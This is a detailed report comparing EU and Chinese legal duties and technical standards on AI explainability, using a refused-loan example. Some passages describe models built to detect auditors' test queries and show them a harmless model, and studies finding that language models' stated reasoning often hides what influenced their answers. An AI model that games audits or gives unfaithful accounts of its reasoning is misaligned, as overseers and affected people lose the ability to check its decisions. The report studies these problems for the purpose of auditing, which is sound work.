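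Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted a model AI law whose general principles include transparency and explainability, but it has no official status. Regulators have continued to issue narrower rules. Besides the ethics review measures, Merits & Tree's bulletin for April and May 2026 lists measures on AI services that imitate human companions, policy opinions on AI agents, and a plan for AI in drug regulation. To learn what it must explain in China, a company therefore has to check the rules for each kind of service and decision.

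The table applies the four questions from the first section to the main documents.

| Document and status | What the explanation covers | Who receives it | Purpose | How anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 (law) | An automated decision with a major effect; content unspecified | The person affected, on request | To protect her from unfair treatment | She can sue if the organisation refuses; a regulator can read the impact assessment |
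| Algorithm provisions, Articles 16 and 17 (binding rules) | Basic principles and purposes; effects on a user in serious cases | Users | To inform and protect users | Anyone can read the published text; no test of accuracy |
| Algorithm provisions, Article 12 (encouragement in binding rules) | Rules for ranking and recommending | Not stated; presumably users | To avoid harm and disputes | No test |
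| Algorithm filing (binding rules) | The algorithm's type, use and risks | The CAC; the public gets a summary | To supervise influential services | Officials review the filing and can inspect the company |
| Generative AI measures, Article 19 (binding rules) | Training data, labelling rules and algorithm design | Government inspectors | To supervise services and content | Inspectors can demand technical and data support |
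| AI ethics review measures (trial rules; content from the 2025 draft) | Purpose, operating logic, risks and efforts to improve explainability | An ethics committee | To limit ethical risks before the work goes ahead | The committee judges; no technical test |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (voluntary standard) | A service's limitations and a summary of its model and algorithms | Users | To inform users of a service that has passed content tests | Assessors check what the provider published |
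| TC260 frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 (guidance) | Internal structure, reasoning logic, interfaces and outputs | Not stated | To make systems predictable, correctable and accountable | Explanations should reflect the real process; no method given |
| AI metrology guideline (guidance that sets research goals) | Internal states of AI systems | Not stated; presumably researchers and testing bodies first | To make performance measurable and reliable | Researchers have still to develop the measurements |

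## How do standards bodies define the same words?

Neither EU nor Chinese law gives a bank much detail on what counts as a good explanation for a refused loan. Companies usually look for that detail in technical standards. Several standards bodies have defined explainability, interpretability and transparency for AI, but their definitions conflict. One body uses "explainability" for what another calls "interpretability", and under the most detailed guide, an explanation doesn't have to describe what the system actually did.

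The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) sets out the basic vocabulary. ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), is a guide to methods of explanation. ISO/IEC 12792 lists facts that an organisation might disclose about an AI system. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, adopted it as *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025). The technical report ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) covers testing AI.

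The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021 and its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. IEEE, an international association of engineers, wrote standard 7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems such as robots. All of these documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

| Word | Document | Operative words | Applied to the refused loan |
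|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | NIST framework | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" | How the network turned the application into a score |
| Explainability | TR 29119-11 | Understanding "how the AI-based system came up with a given result" | How the system arrived at this refusal |
| Explainability | ISO/IEC 22989 | Ability to "express important factors influencing the AI system results" | Her income and missed payments mattered most |
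| Explainability | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Enables an audience "to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" | Reasons in a form that this applicant can follow |
| Interpretability | NIST framework | "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes" | What a score of 540 means for a lending decision |
| Interpretability | TR 29119-11 | Understanding "how the underlying (AI) technology works" | How the network works |
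| Transparency | NIST framework | Availability of information about a system and its outputs | Whether she can find out that a network scored her |
| Transparency | ISO/IEC 22989 and 12792 | "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders" | Whether she, the bank and the regulator each get the facts they need |
| Transparency | IEEE 7001 | Honest information "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior" | Why the bank refused her |

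### Mechanisms, meanings and reasons

According to NIST, transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to uncover the mechanisms inside a network, so their work is closer to what NIST calls explainability.

NIST's idea of explainability only partly matches mechanistic interpretability. NIST suggests that organisations address poor explainability by describing how a system works, at a level suited to the reader's role and knowledge. A loan officer might need only a paragraph, which the bank could write without tracing the model's internal features.

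ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 uses "explainability" for understanding a particular result and "interpretability" for understanding how the technology works, which is almost the reverse of NIST's usage. Many English-speaking specialists use the words as the ISO/IEC report does. A company that asked for "interpretability" in NIST's sense, wanting to know what a score meant, could therefore receive an analysis of a network's internals instead.

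Standard 22989 avoids the problem by defining only explainability. The American technology trade association ITI adopted that definition in its policy principles. ITI (2022) explained that the definition concerns why a system made a decision, not whether that decision was the best one, and noted that people often use "interpretability" to mean the same thing. The bank could meet this definition by telling the applicant which facts about her mattered most, provided those facts actually influenced the result.

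In TS 6254, ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. They use "explainability" as an umbrella term so that companies can use the guide whichever word a regulation contains. This is practical, but the document gives little help to anyone who needs to know what "interpretability" means, even though the word is in its title. ISO/IEC's draft of March 2025 has thirty definitions, but it defines interpretability only in the form of "intrinsic interpretability". A model has this property if its structure or content shows its criteria and decision process intelligibly. A note adds that a model with millions of parameters doesn't usually qualify, so the definition generally excludes large neural networks.

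### Explanations that need not be faithful

The draft of TS 6254 distinguishes two kinds of reason. A "rationale" identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A "justification" is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. An explanation can express either in a form that people understand.

Suppose the bank's network refused the applicant because of her unstable earnings, but the bank tells her that two missed payments are enough to refuse her. If the bank's lending policy supports that statement, the statement is a justification, and the draft counts it as an explanation even though the missed payments played no part in the network's decision. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to her data, so under the GDPR the bank should give her the rationale. ISO and IEC intend the guide to help companies comply with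 regulation, but a bank that followed only this definition could still break the law.

The same draft does list aims that a justification can't serve, including finding the causes of a wrong decision and making sure the system decided "for the right reasons". The choice between the two kinds of reason therefore depends on the explanation's purpose, which someone has to specify.

The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes suggested by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. One natural measure is the share of cases that match. Suppose the bank checks two explanations against 200 past applications. The first is that the network refuses people who earn less than a certain amount, and the second is that it refuses people from certain postcodes. Each matches 188 decisions, so both have a behavioural accuracy of 94%. If the network uses income and ignores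 postcodes, only the first is faithful, but this measure doesn't distinguish them. Rudin made the same objection to explanations based on imitations of a model. The thirty definitions include no term for faithfulness.

The draft also uses "feature" in a way that is likely to confuse safety researchers. It defines a feature as a measurable property of an object or event, and a "feature-based explanation" concerns the features that go into the model, such as income. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use "feature" for something the network represents internally. A request for a feature-based explanation could therefore produce a ranking of inputs or a study of activations, depending on who received it.

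The draft defines a "post-hoc explanation" as any explanation that comes from analysing a model after training. Attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders fit that definition, although Lipton used "post-hoc" for methods that don't show how a model works. The draft also distinguishes, more clearly than ordinary usage does, between a "closed box", from which a program can obtain only outputs, and an "opaque box", which lacks intrinsic interpretability. A model with white-box access is no longer a closed box, but the access doesn't make an opaque model easier to understand.

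### How a definition travels

The members of SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, are national standards bodies with one vote each. China takes part through the Standardization Administration of China, and European countries take part separately through bodies such as Germany's DIN. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and was working on another 48, according to the Luxembourg government data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026).

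An international standard becomes a national one only when a national standards body adopts it. European countries often adopt ISO/IEC texts together through CEN and CENELEC, which adopted the vocabulary in 22989 as a European standard in 2023. BSI (2023), the British standards body, published an identical British version. CEN and CENELEC also adopted 12792 without changes. Standards bodies in 34 countries, including several outside the EU, then had until May 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. The German edition, DIN's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2026), is dated July.

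China can copy an international text exactly as a GB/T standard, modify it or write a new one. GB/T 45081-2024 is identical to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI. China wrote its own terminology standard, GB/T 41867-2022, but its definition of 可解释性 closely follows the one in ISO/IEC 22989. The Chinese standard defines the term as a system's ability to express the important factors affecting its results in a way that people can understand.

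Chinese and European national standards define explainability in nearly the same way, while NIST defines it differently. The shared definition covers only which factors mattered to a system's results, whereas TC260's governance frameworks also use 可解释性 for a system's internal structure and reasoning logic. China's official documents therefore differ from one another on this word more than the Chinese and European terminology standards do.

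### Where explainability sits in China's plan

In June 2024 four Chinese government bodies, including MIIT and the CAC, issued a guide to the AI standards that China planned to write. CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025) is an English translation of it. The guide's targets for 2026 were to write more than 50 new national and industry standards and to participate in at least 20 international ones.

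The planned system has seven parts, from basic terminology to uses in particular industries. The last part, on safety and governance, has one branch for safety and security and another for governance. The guide places explainability in the governance branch, next to fairness, ethical risk assessment and ethics review. The safety and security branch covers the safety of algorithms and models, and its description doesn't mention explainability. The descriptions of planned standards for machine learning and large models, which cover matters such as training data, performance and deployment, don't mention it either.

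This placement fits the ethics review measures of 2026 better than it fits TC260's frameworks, which treat poor explainability as a safety risk. It probably affects who drafts the eventual standards, though it doesn't determine what they will contain. Specialists in fairness and ethics review are more likely to think of a person refused a loan than of a model with a hidden objective.

The guide calls for "evaluation methods" as well as technical requirements for explainability. These methods could include a test, but the guide doesn't specify one.

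### The unfinished European standard

JTC 21, a committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the AI Act at the Commission's request. It can adopt ISO/IEC texts, but it doesn't always think they suit the Act. In 2024 it declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, according to the European trade union confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2024). In other cases the international and European bodies divide the work. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes complementary international and European standards for logging, the automatic recording of what a system does.

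The European standard on transparency is prEN 18229-2 ("pr" marks a draft), Part 2 of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. The committee has reorganised the series more than once. An early plan recorded by the Serbian standards body, ISS, put logging, transparency and human oversight in a single part. In March 2026 the project register still listed a combined part titled "Transparency and human oversight" (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). By the summer each subject had its own part.

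| Part | Subject | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft sent out for comment in May |
| 2 | Transparency | Still under development in July |
| 3 | Human oversight | Draft published in August, with comments due by 7 October |

Part 2 did not appear to have gone out for comment by early December. CEN-CENELEC describe it as providing "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for transparency, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The description does not mention any method of explanation.

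Part 2 will also need a definition of transparency. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), takes some terms from the AI Act, such as "provider", and others from international standards, such as "life cycle". If Part 2 follows the Act's recitals, transparency will include explainability, whereas under ISO/IEC 22989 it would mean only that the right people receive appropriate information.

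The draft on human oversight is further along and deals more directly with explanation. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists a clause on "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", which echoes Article 14 of the Act. The clause is about a page long. It has one heading on helping overseers interpret a system's outputs and another on training material for them, and neither heading names a technique.

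Part 2 could be published quickly once a draft is ready. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the usual final vote if the comment stage ended in approval (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The drafters would then deal with any comments in the next version, so the first published version could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

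A published standard gains its legal effect, a presumption of conformity, only if the European Commission reviews it and decides to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced such a citation for EN 18286 on 19 October 2026. That standard covers quality management, so it doesn't specify what a bank's loan officers need to understand about a score.

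The drafting process has drawn complaints about secrecy. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards organisations develop AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

### Could an explanation fail?

To test an explanation, someone must first specify what would make it wrong or useless. ISO/IEC 22989 defines vocabulary and ISO/IEC 12792 lists information to help organisations decide what to disclose, but neither is meant to set such criteria. CEN-CENELEC's European edition of 12792 lets an organisation weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each item and choose the level of transparency it needs. A regulator could use the list to notice that a bank had left out its error rates, but not to check whether the reasons the bank gave an applicant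 were true.

IEEE 7001 is the most explicit about testing. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users and accident investigators, and an assessor can check which level a system reaches. To reach one of the higher levels for users, a robot must answer immediately when a person asks why it has just done something. A false answer would conflict with the standard's definition of transparency, which requires honest information, but detecting a false answer is harder than checking that the robot can answer.

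NIST's four principles come closest to requiring faithfulness. The first is that a system should supply evidence or reasons, the second is that the intended audience should be able to understand them, and the third is that they should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. The fourth is that a system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The bank's sentence about missed payments would satisfy the first two principles and fail the third. But NIST doesn't specify how to measure an explanation's accuracy or what level is sufficient, and its principles are voluntary.

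TS 6254 has a clause on evaluating explanations, and two of the draft's terms could be turned into tests. An explanation with low behavioural accuracy predicts the wrong decisions. An explanation has "simulatability" if people can apply it in their heads to work out the output. The bank could test simulatability by giving loan officers the explanation and twenty new applications, then counting how many of the network's decisions they predict correctly. But ISO and IEC offer the document as guidance, so a company that did badly would not be breaking a requirement.

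None of these standards makes access to a model's internals a general condition of explainability. TS 6254 lists ablation among its methods. In machine learning, this usually means removing part of a system, possibly a part inside the model, and measuring what changes. 12792 has an entry on "access to internal elements", but an organisation can decide that such disclosure is inappropriate, for instance because its source code is proprietary. Another chapter covers a model's "internal functioning", but it mostly lists facts the developer already knows, such as the type of algorithm, the training procedure and the computing hardware.

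Tests without internal access can catch many bad explanations. The bank could expose the one about postcodes by changing only an applicant's postcode and running the network again. These tests work less well when two accounts of a model predict the same outputs. In Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas example, the answer alone couldn't show whether the model had identified the state first.

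## Could mechanistic interpretability meet the legal duties, and do the duties call for it?

An accurate description of a network's internals would usually be a poor explanation for the person affected, though it could help a regulator check whether a simpler explanation is true. Neither EU nor Chinese law requires a company to analyse its model's internals. A bank can probably comply by using documents, a counterfactual and a ranking of the inputs that mattered. But these can mislead, and the laws provide few ways to find out when they do.

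### A perfect account of a refused loan

Suppose researchers trace the whole computation behind the refused loan and give the applicant a diagram of 400 internal features and the strength of every link between them, along with the experiments that confirmed each link. This would probably be too complex to count as an explanation under the CJEU's ruling. The sentence about earning £45,000 could satisfy a court, even though it doesn't describe how the network works.

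The Austrian credit case shows why a court might want both kinds of information. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) reports that the agency told CK it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. An expert working for the Vienna court thought she needed much more, including the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. Most of this information would help someone verify the explanation much more than it would help CK understand it.

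Researchers could instead summarise their diagram by saying that the network treated her irregular income as a sign of unstable earnings, and that this lowered her score more than anything else. She could understand that, but a summary leaves things out. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a general version of Rudin's point that a simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose the shortest program for the bank's network is a million bits long and the explanation is a program of a thousand bits. If the explanation matched the network on every possible application, it would compute the same function, so the shortest program could not be a million bits long.

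Rao concludes that no regulation can allow unrestricted AI capabilities while also ensuring negligible error and explanations people can understand. However, Rao's theorem concerns explanations that stand in for the whole model. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of cases. The applicant needs only this kind of explanation. The theorem is a bigger problem for the provider's technical documentation, which must describe the system's general logic.

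### Would two analysts agree?

A regulator can rely on an internal analysis only if another competent analyst would reach a compatible conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this for circuit discovery, a family of methods for finding the small set of connections in a network responsible for a behaviour. The test used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, which had to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

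Circuit discovery involves many choices with no agreed answer, such as how to switch off a connection and how to measure the effect. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of options taken from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement that a company might file under Annex IV of the AI Act, for example that the behaviour depends mainly on the early layers. More than half the combinations produced no circuit that met the study's criteria, which left 7,561 statements to compare.

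Mahale calculated how often two of these statements would differ:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the total number of analyses, and n is the number that produce a particular statement. If six of ten analyses produce "early layers" and four produce "late layers", F is 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 53%. In the experiment F was 73%. The most common statement, which made up 41% of the total, was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers. The next, at 28%, was that it came mainly from late layers. Mahale suggests that a company should file such a statement only if at least 80% of defensible analyses support it, or 90% or 95% under stricter rules.

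Standards could reduce the disagreement. When every analysis used the same measure of success, F fell to 59%. It fell to 27% when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statements. Circuits of a given size also agreed with each other more than random ones did, so the method's results were not purely random. But even the simplest statement for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, differed in 40% of pairs.

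This result comes from one small, old model and one task, and Mahale has not yet run the planned replication on a second model. Mahale also had to guess what a company would file. A regulator may not care which layers produce the scores, and a statement that income and payment history drive them might be more stable. Still, a bank that filed a single circuit analysis as fact would take a considerable risk.

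### Checking whether a reason is the real one

The case for internal analysis is stronger when an inspector will be reading the results. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so somebody has to be able to tell a real reason from a plausible one. Data protection authorities have the power to check this, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need for their tasks, which could reasonably include a model's weights.

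Inspectors often won't need mechanistic interpretability. An inspector can test the claim about £45,000 by running the application again. This becomes harder when several entries carry the same information. Suppose the network uses the applicant's postcode, first name and spending to estimate her ethnic origin, and lowers her score because of it. Changing any one of these entries might barely move the score, because the network could still estimate her origin from the other two. The inspector could find the problem by changing all three together, but would have to guess which entries to change. A researcher who found an internal feature for ethnic origin could suppress it and see whether the score rose.

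A similar approach has worked outside lending. Orgad and colleagues cite research by Ahsan and colleagues in which activation patching helped show when language models rely on patients' demographic details in clinical predictions. In the loan case, the bank could give the applicant a plain reason, and the authority could use internal analysis to check that reason when reruns are inconclusive.

The tools are not yet reliable enough to do this routinely. In the *Pando* experiments, most internal tools were better at showing which facts a model had read than which facts had decided its answer. An inspector who found a feature for ethnic origin would have learned little about whether it affected the answer without the intervention that followed.

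### Complying without looking inside

A company can probably meet most of the duties without mechanistic interpretability. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argued that a provider could supply everything Article 13 of the AI Act required "in an entirely black-box fashion", by telling deployers how to use the system and giving them statistics about its outputs. They were writing about the Commission's 2021 draft, but the final article also relies heavily on instructions for use.

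Busuioc and colleagues mainly object that explanation has displaced disclosure. Disclosure lets outsiders see the documents, data or code for themselves, whereas in what they call communication, the company chooses how to describe something it keeps hidden. They compare this with the European Central Bank, which responded to demands for openness by arguing that transparency meant explaining its decisions clearly, while resisting giving access to the raw material.

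Counterfactual explanations illustrate the problem. Suppose the applicant would have got the loan with either an income of £45,000 or a different postcode. The bank will prefer to tell her about the income, because mentioning the postcode might lead to a discrimination claim. A test of accuracy wouldn't catch this omission, since what the bank told her is true.

The usual objection to disclosure is that it doesn't help people who can't understand the material. Busuioc and colleagues answer that journalists, academics and campaigners can examine it on everyone else's behalf. This answer is weaker for a large neural network, because even experts can't read its weights. Progress in mechanistic interpretability would strengthen it, because outsiders with the weights could learn more from them. So although Busuioc and colleagues criticise technical explanation methods, better interpretability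 methods would support their case for disclosure.

Parliament and the Council addressed some of the concerns about the draft AI Act. The draft gave affected people no right to an explanation and no way to complain to the authorities. The final Act gives them both, though the company still writes the explanation.

In *Get Your Act Together*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) attribute the gap between the law and explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops explanation methods, to different ideas of transparency. XAI researchers mostly treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while lawyers treat it as a means to other things, such as holding someone responsible when a decision is wrong. Even if an algorithm were perfectly explained, there could still be nobody accountable for a refusal. Gyevnar and colleagues think it is a mistake to read the Act's requirements as engineering instructions.

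They also found that the draft left practical questions open. An explanation tool may itself count as an AI system, in which case it is unclear whether the bank should have it assessed separately. They would assess the tool and the network together. If the bank later replaces an outdated tool without changing the network, the bank might have to repeat certification, which could discourage it from improving its explanations. They argue that explanations need strict quality control because a wrong explanation may do more harm than no explanation.

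Practitioners seem to have similar worries. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews about the AI Act with eight legal, compliance and technical experts, held between December 2024 and March 2025. The experts complained that explainability had no settled definition, that the Act gave little practical guidance, and that many organisations lacked people who could use the tools properly. Several expected companies to adopt superficial explanations just to comply. Only eight of the 50 people approached took part, so the study can't show how common these views are, but it does show that some people who work on compliance think the duties might be easy to meet superficially.

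*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 experts on regulation and design, using a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud as an example. The experts saw explanation as most useful when it helps people challenge a decision. They also warned that neither explanation nor a right to object achieves much if the policy behind the system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. For example, a claimant might understand why the algorithm flagged her but still be unable to change the rule.

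### How post-hoc explanations mislead

Researchers have known for years that post-hoc explanations can look convincing and be wrong. In an early example from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image network's weights with random values and found that saliency maps from some methods barely changed. Those maps apparently traced mainly the edges of objects, so they would have looked persuasive even though they depended little on the network's training.

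In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a company could deliberately mislead people by attacking two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case. SHAP takes the gap between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the entries on her form. Suppose the average is 600 and the applicant scores 540. With her income and other people's payment records, the network gives 570 on average. With her payment record and other people's incomes, it gives 590. Her income therefore lowers her score by 30 points if it is added first (600 to 570) and by 50 if it is added second (590 to 540), so SHAP assigns it the average, 40. Her payment record gets the remaining 20.

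To obtain the 570 and the 590, SHAP has to run the model on made-up applications, and LIME also relies on artificial cases. Slack and colleagues built models that decided purely by a sensitive characteristic such as race, then added a component that detected artificial cases and passed them to a harmless model. The explanations were therefore based mostly on the harmless model and often attributed the outcome to an irrelevant fact, while real people still got the biased decisions. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP than against LIME.

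Counterfactuals, the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, can also be manipulated. Busuioc and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Slack and colleagues trained models to look fair to an auditor who compared the changes that different groups would need to make to get a different decision. Slightly altering the data revealed much easier changes for one group. Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue more generally that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the giver and receiver of the explanation have opposing interests, as a bank and an applicant it has refused do.

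A more recent attempt to match methods to the AI Act had more hopeful results. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) read Article 86 as requiring explanations that are faithful, stable and short. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties like these. SHAP scored best overall for Article 86, and got 4 for resistance to manipulation, compared with 1 for LIME. A method that generates counterfactuals got 5 for mentioning only things that matter, but 1 for stability, because it may suggest different changes each time it is run.

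Sovrano and colleagues reached these scores by judgement, starting from ChatGPT's estimates and revising all of them after reading the research. They warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The 4 for SHAP also looks generous after the 2020 attack. The choice of methods matters more than the scores for working out what the law calls for. All ten methods work from a model's inputs and outputs, so even researchers who think the Act requires faithful explanations looked for them without examining the model's internals.

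### Is a language model's written reasoning faithful?

A bank might instead use a language model and copy the model's stated reasons into the refusal letter. Researchers usually test such reasons with hints. As *CRoS* (2026) describes the method, they take questions that a model answers correctly and add a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They then measure how often, when the model switches to that answer, its reasoning mentions the hint's influence. If the model switches on 50 questions and its reasoning mentions the influence on 20 of them, the score is 40%.

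In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the influence of hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young ran a similar test on 12 openly available models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%), and it was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

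The exact figures depend on the classification method. Young notes that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same 10,276 answers. The models tested are also well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. The spread between models is more useful, because it means a regulator can't assume a model's written reasoning is faithful, or unfaithful, without testing that model.

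Where a model admits the influence also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model's working mentioned the hint but its final answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. Mentions were counted by keyword, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. But a refused applicant would normally see only the final answer, so she would not see even a mention that appeared in the working.

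Incomplete written reasoning can still be useful for safety monitoring, since it may reveal dangerous plans. The GDPR standard is more demanding. If the branch manager's note in the file caused the refusal but the letter gave the applicant's income as the reason, the bank would not have described the procedure it actually applied. Young cites research suggesting that a model's internal representations can contain information missing from its written reasoning, so probes might help find such gaps.

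For AI agents that carry out many steps, ordinary records may be more useful than either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance will depend on reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool use, the approvals it received and the results. A log would show that the agent had opened the manager's note, but not whether the note changed the decision. To test that, the bank could remove the note and run the case again.

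### Does the law "mandate explainability"?

Researchers often cite regulation as a reason for their work. Orgad and colleagues write that the AI Act "mandates explainability" for high-risk systems, and cite Article 86. The article requires a bank that uses such a system to explain a decision, but the bank could do that without knowing anything about the network's internal features.

Other papers overstate or understate what the Act requires. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) states that Article 13 requires explanations good enough for people to understand and contest decisions. Article 13 is about information for deployers, so that description fits the GDPR much better. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) claims that the Act doesn't refer to explainability at all. The final text refers to it in Recital 27 and requires explanations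 in Article 86, although the paper is right that the Act sets no precise threshold. Some of the confusion comes from the Act's drafts. Article 86 did not exist when Bordt and colleagues wrote that there was arguably no explainability obligation for high-risk systems.

Two other provisions give the claim some support. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) argued from the draft Act that Article 14, on human oversight, may indirectly require explanations of individual outputs, because an overseer usually has to judge one case at a time. Annex IV, as Mahale quotes it, also requires the provider's documentation to include an assessment of the "technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs". A provider must therefore consider such measures, but it could conclude that a SHAP ranking is enough. Explanation methods also cover only part of what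 the Act requires. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) is optimistic about these methods but accepts that companies will also need risk management, legal assessments and technical standards.

Chinese law supports the claim even less, since TC260's call for accurate explanations is voluntary and the binding duties are less demanding.

The law gives researchers a good reason to develop explanations that people can use and a reasonable one to test whether explanations are true. It gives them only an indirect reason to reverse-engineer networks, which is that doing so may turn out to be the best way to test explanations.

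### Where the two overlap

Internal analysis could add something the law needs to bias audits. The attack by Slack and colleagues worked because the auditors saw only inputs and outputs. An auditor with access to the model's weights could look for the component that separates real applications from artificial ones, disable it and repeat the test. The auditor would still need to suspect that such a component existed, but wouldn't need to guess which combination of entries revealed an applicant's ethnic origin.

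Mechanistic interpretability could also support human oversight. A loan officer is unlikely to benefit from a diagram of features, and Orgad and colleagues cite evidence that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance. But they also cite research that uses a model's internal representations to estimate its uncertainty or predict errors on unfamiliar cases. A system could use these methods to warn the officer that an application's score is unreliable. The officer could then send the case to a colleague without knowing how the warning works. Article 14 is meant to make this sort of intervention possible.

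Of the legal duties, mechanistic interpretability best fits the evaluation of general-purpose models. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that understanding a model's internals could help companies meet their duty under the AI Act to evaluate models with systemic risk. Specialists read these evaluations, so the explanations don't have to be short enough for a loan applicant. The Commission can also demand the access that interpretability methods require, and behavioural tests could miss some of the risks.

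But the evaluators would often want to know that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, and Orgad and colleagues describe verifying this as a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public. Any positive finding would also have to survive the kind of test Mahale ran, because a company facing a large fine will hire its own analysts to challenge it.

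## What do Chinese researchers study under the name of interpretability?

Chinese researchers use 可解释性 for mathematical theories of deep learning, methods that trace an output back to the inputs, and analysis of a model's internals. The last closely resembles what Anthropic and Google DeepMind call mechanistic interpretability, and often uses the same tools on the same models. The term's meaning therefore differs more between professions than between countries, although interpretability researchers also disagree among themselves.

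### What the state funds

In 2021 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a major public funder of basic research, opened a programme on 可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法 ("explainable and generalisable next-generation AI methods"). In its call for proposals, the foundation described deep learning as fragile, hard to explain and too dependent on data. The programme's goals are to work out the basic principles of deep learning, build new methods that combine rules with learning, and apply them in the sciences.

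Under the first aim, the foundation asked for theories of which functions networks can approximate, how well they generalise to new data and whether their training converges. Such a theory might explain why neural networks work, but it wouldn't show why a particular network refused a loan application. The second aim, to replace opaque models with more readable ones, is closer to Rudin's advice. A team could study the internals of existing models under the first aim, but the foundation didn't specifically ask for that.

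The foundation's wording matters because independent researchers have few other sources of money. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Nick Corvino's essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, where he describes independent AI safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". Most people who want to study model internals in China need a job at a university, a company or a state-backed laboratory.

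### Interactions between inputs

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University studies interactions, the effects that several inputs have together beyond what each has separately. The group runs the network many times with different inputs masked. If v(T) is the output when the network sees only the inputs in T, the interaction of a set of inputs S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

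For two inputs, a and b, this becomes

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

For the loan applicant's income and payment record in the SHAP example, this gives 540 − 570 − 590 + 600, or −20. SHAP divides these shared 20 points equally between the two entries. Listing the 20 points separately shows that the network deducts more for the combination than for the two problems added together.

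A form with ten entries has 1,024 subsets of entries, so a complete list of interactions would be too long to be useful. The group's main finding is that trained networks usually have only a few interactions with much effect, and that those few nearly reproduce the network's output however one masks the input. The group later proved that this should happen under certain mathematical conditions.

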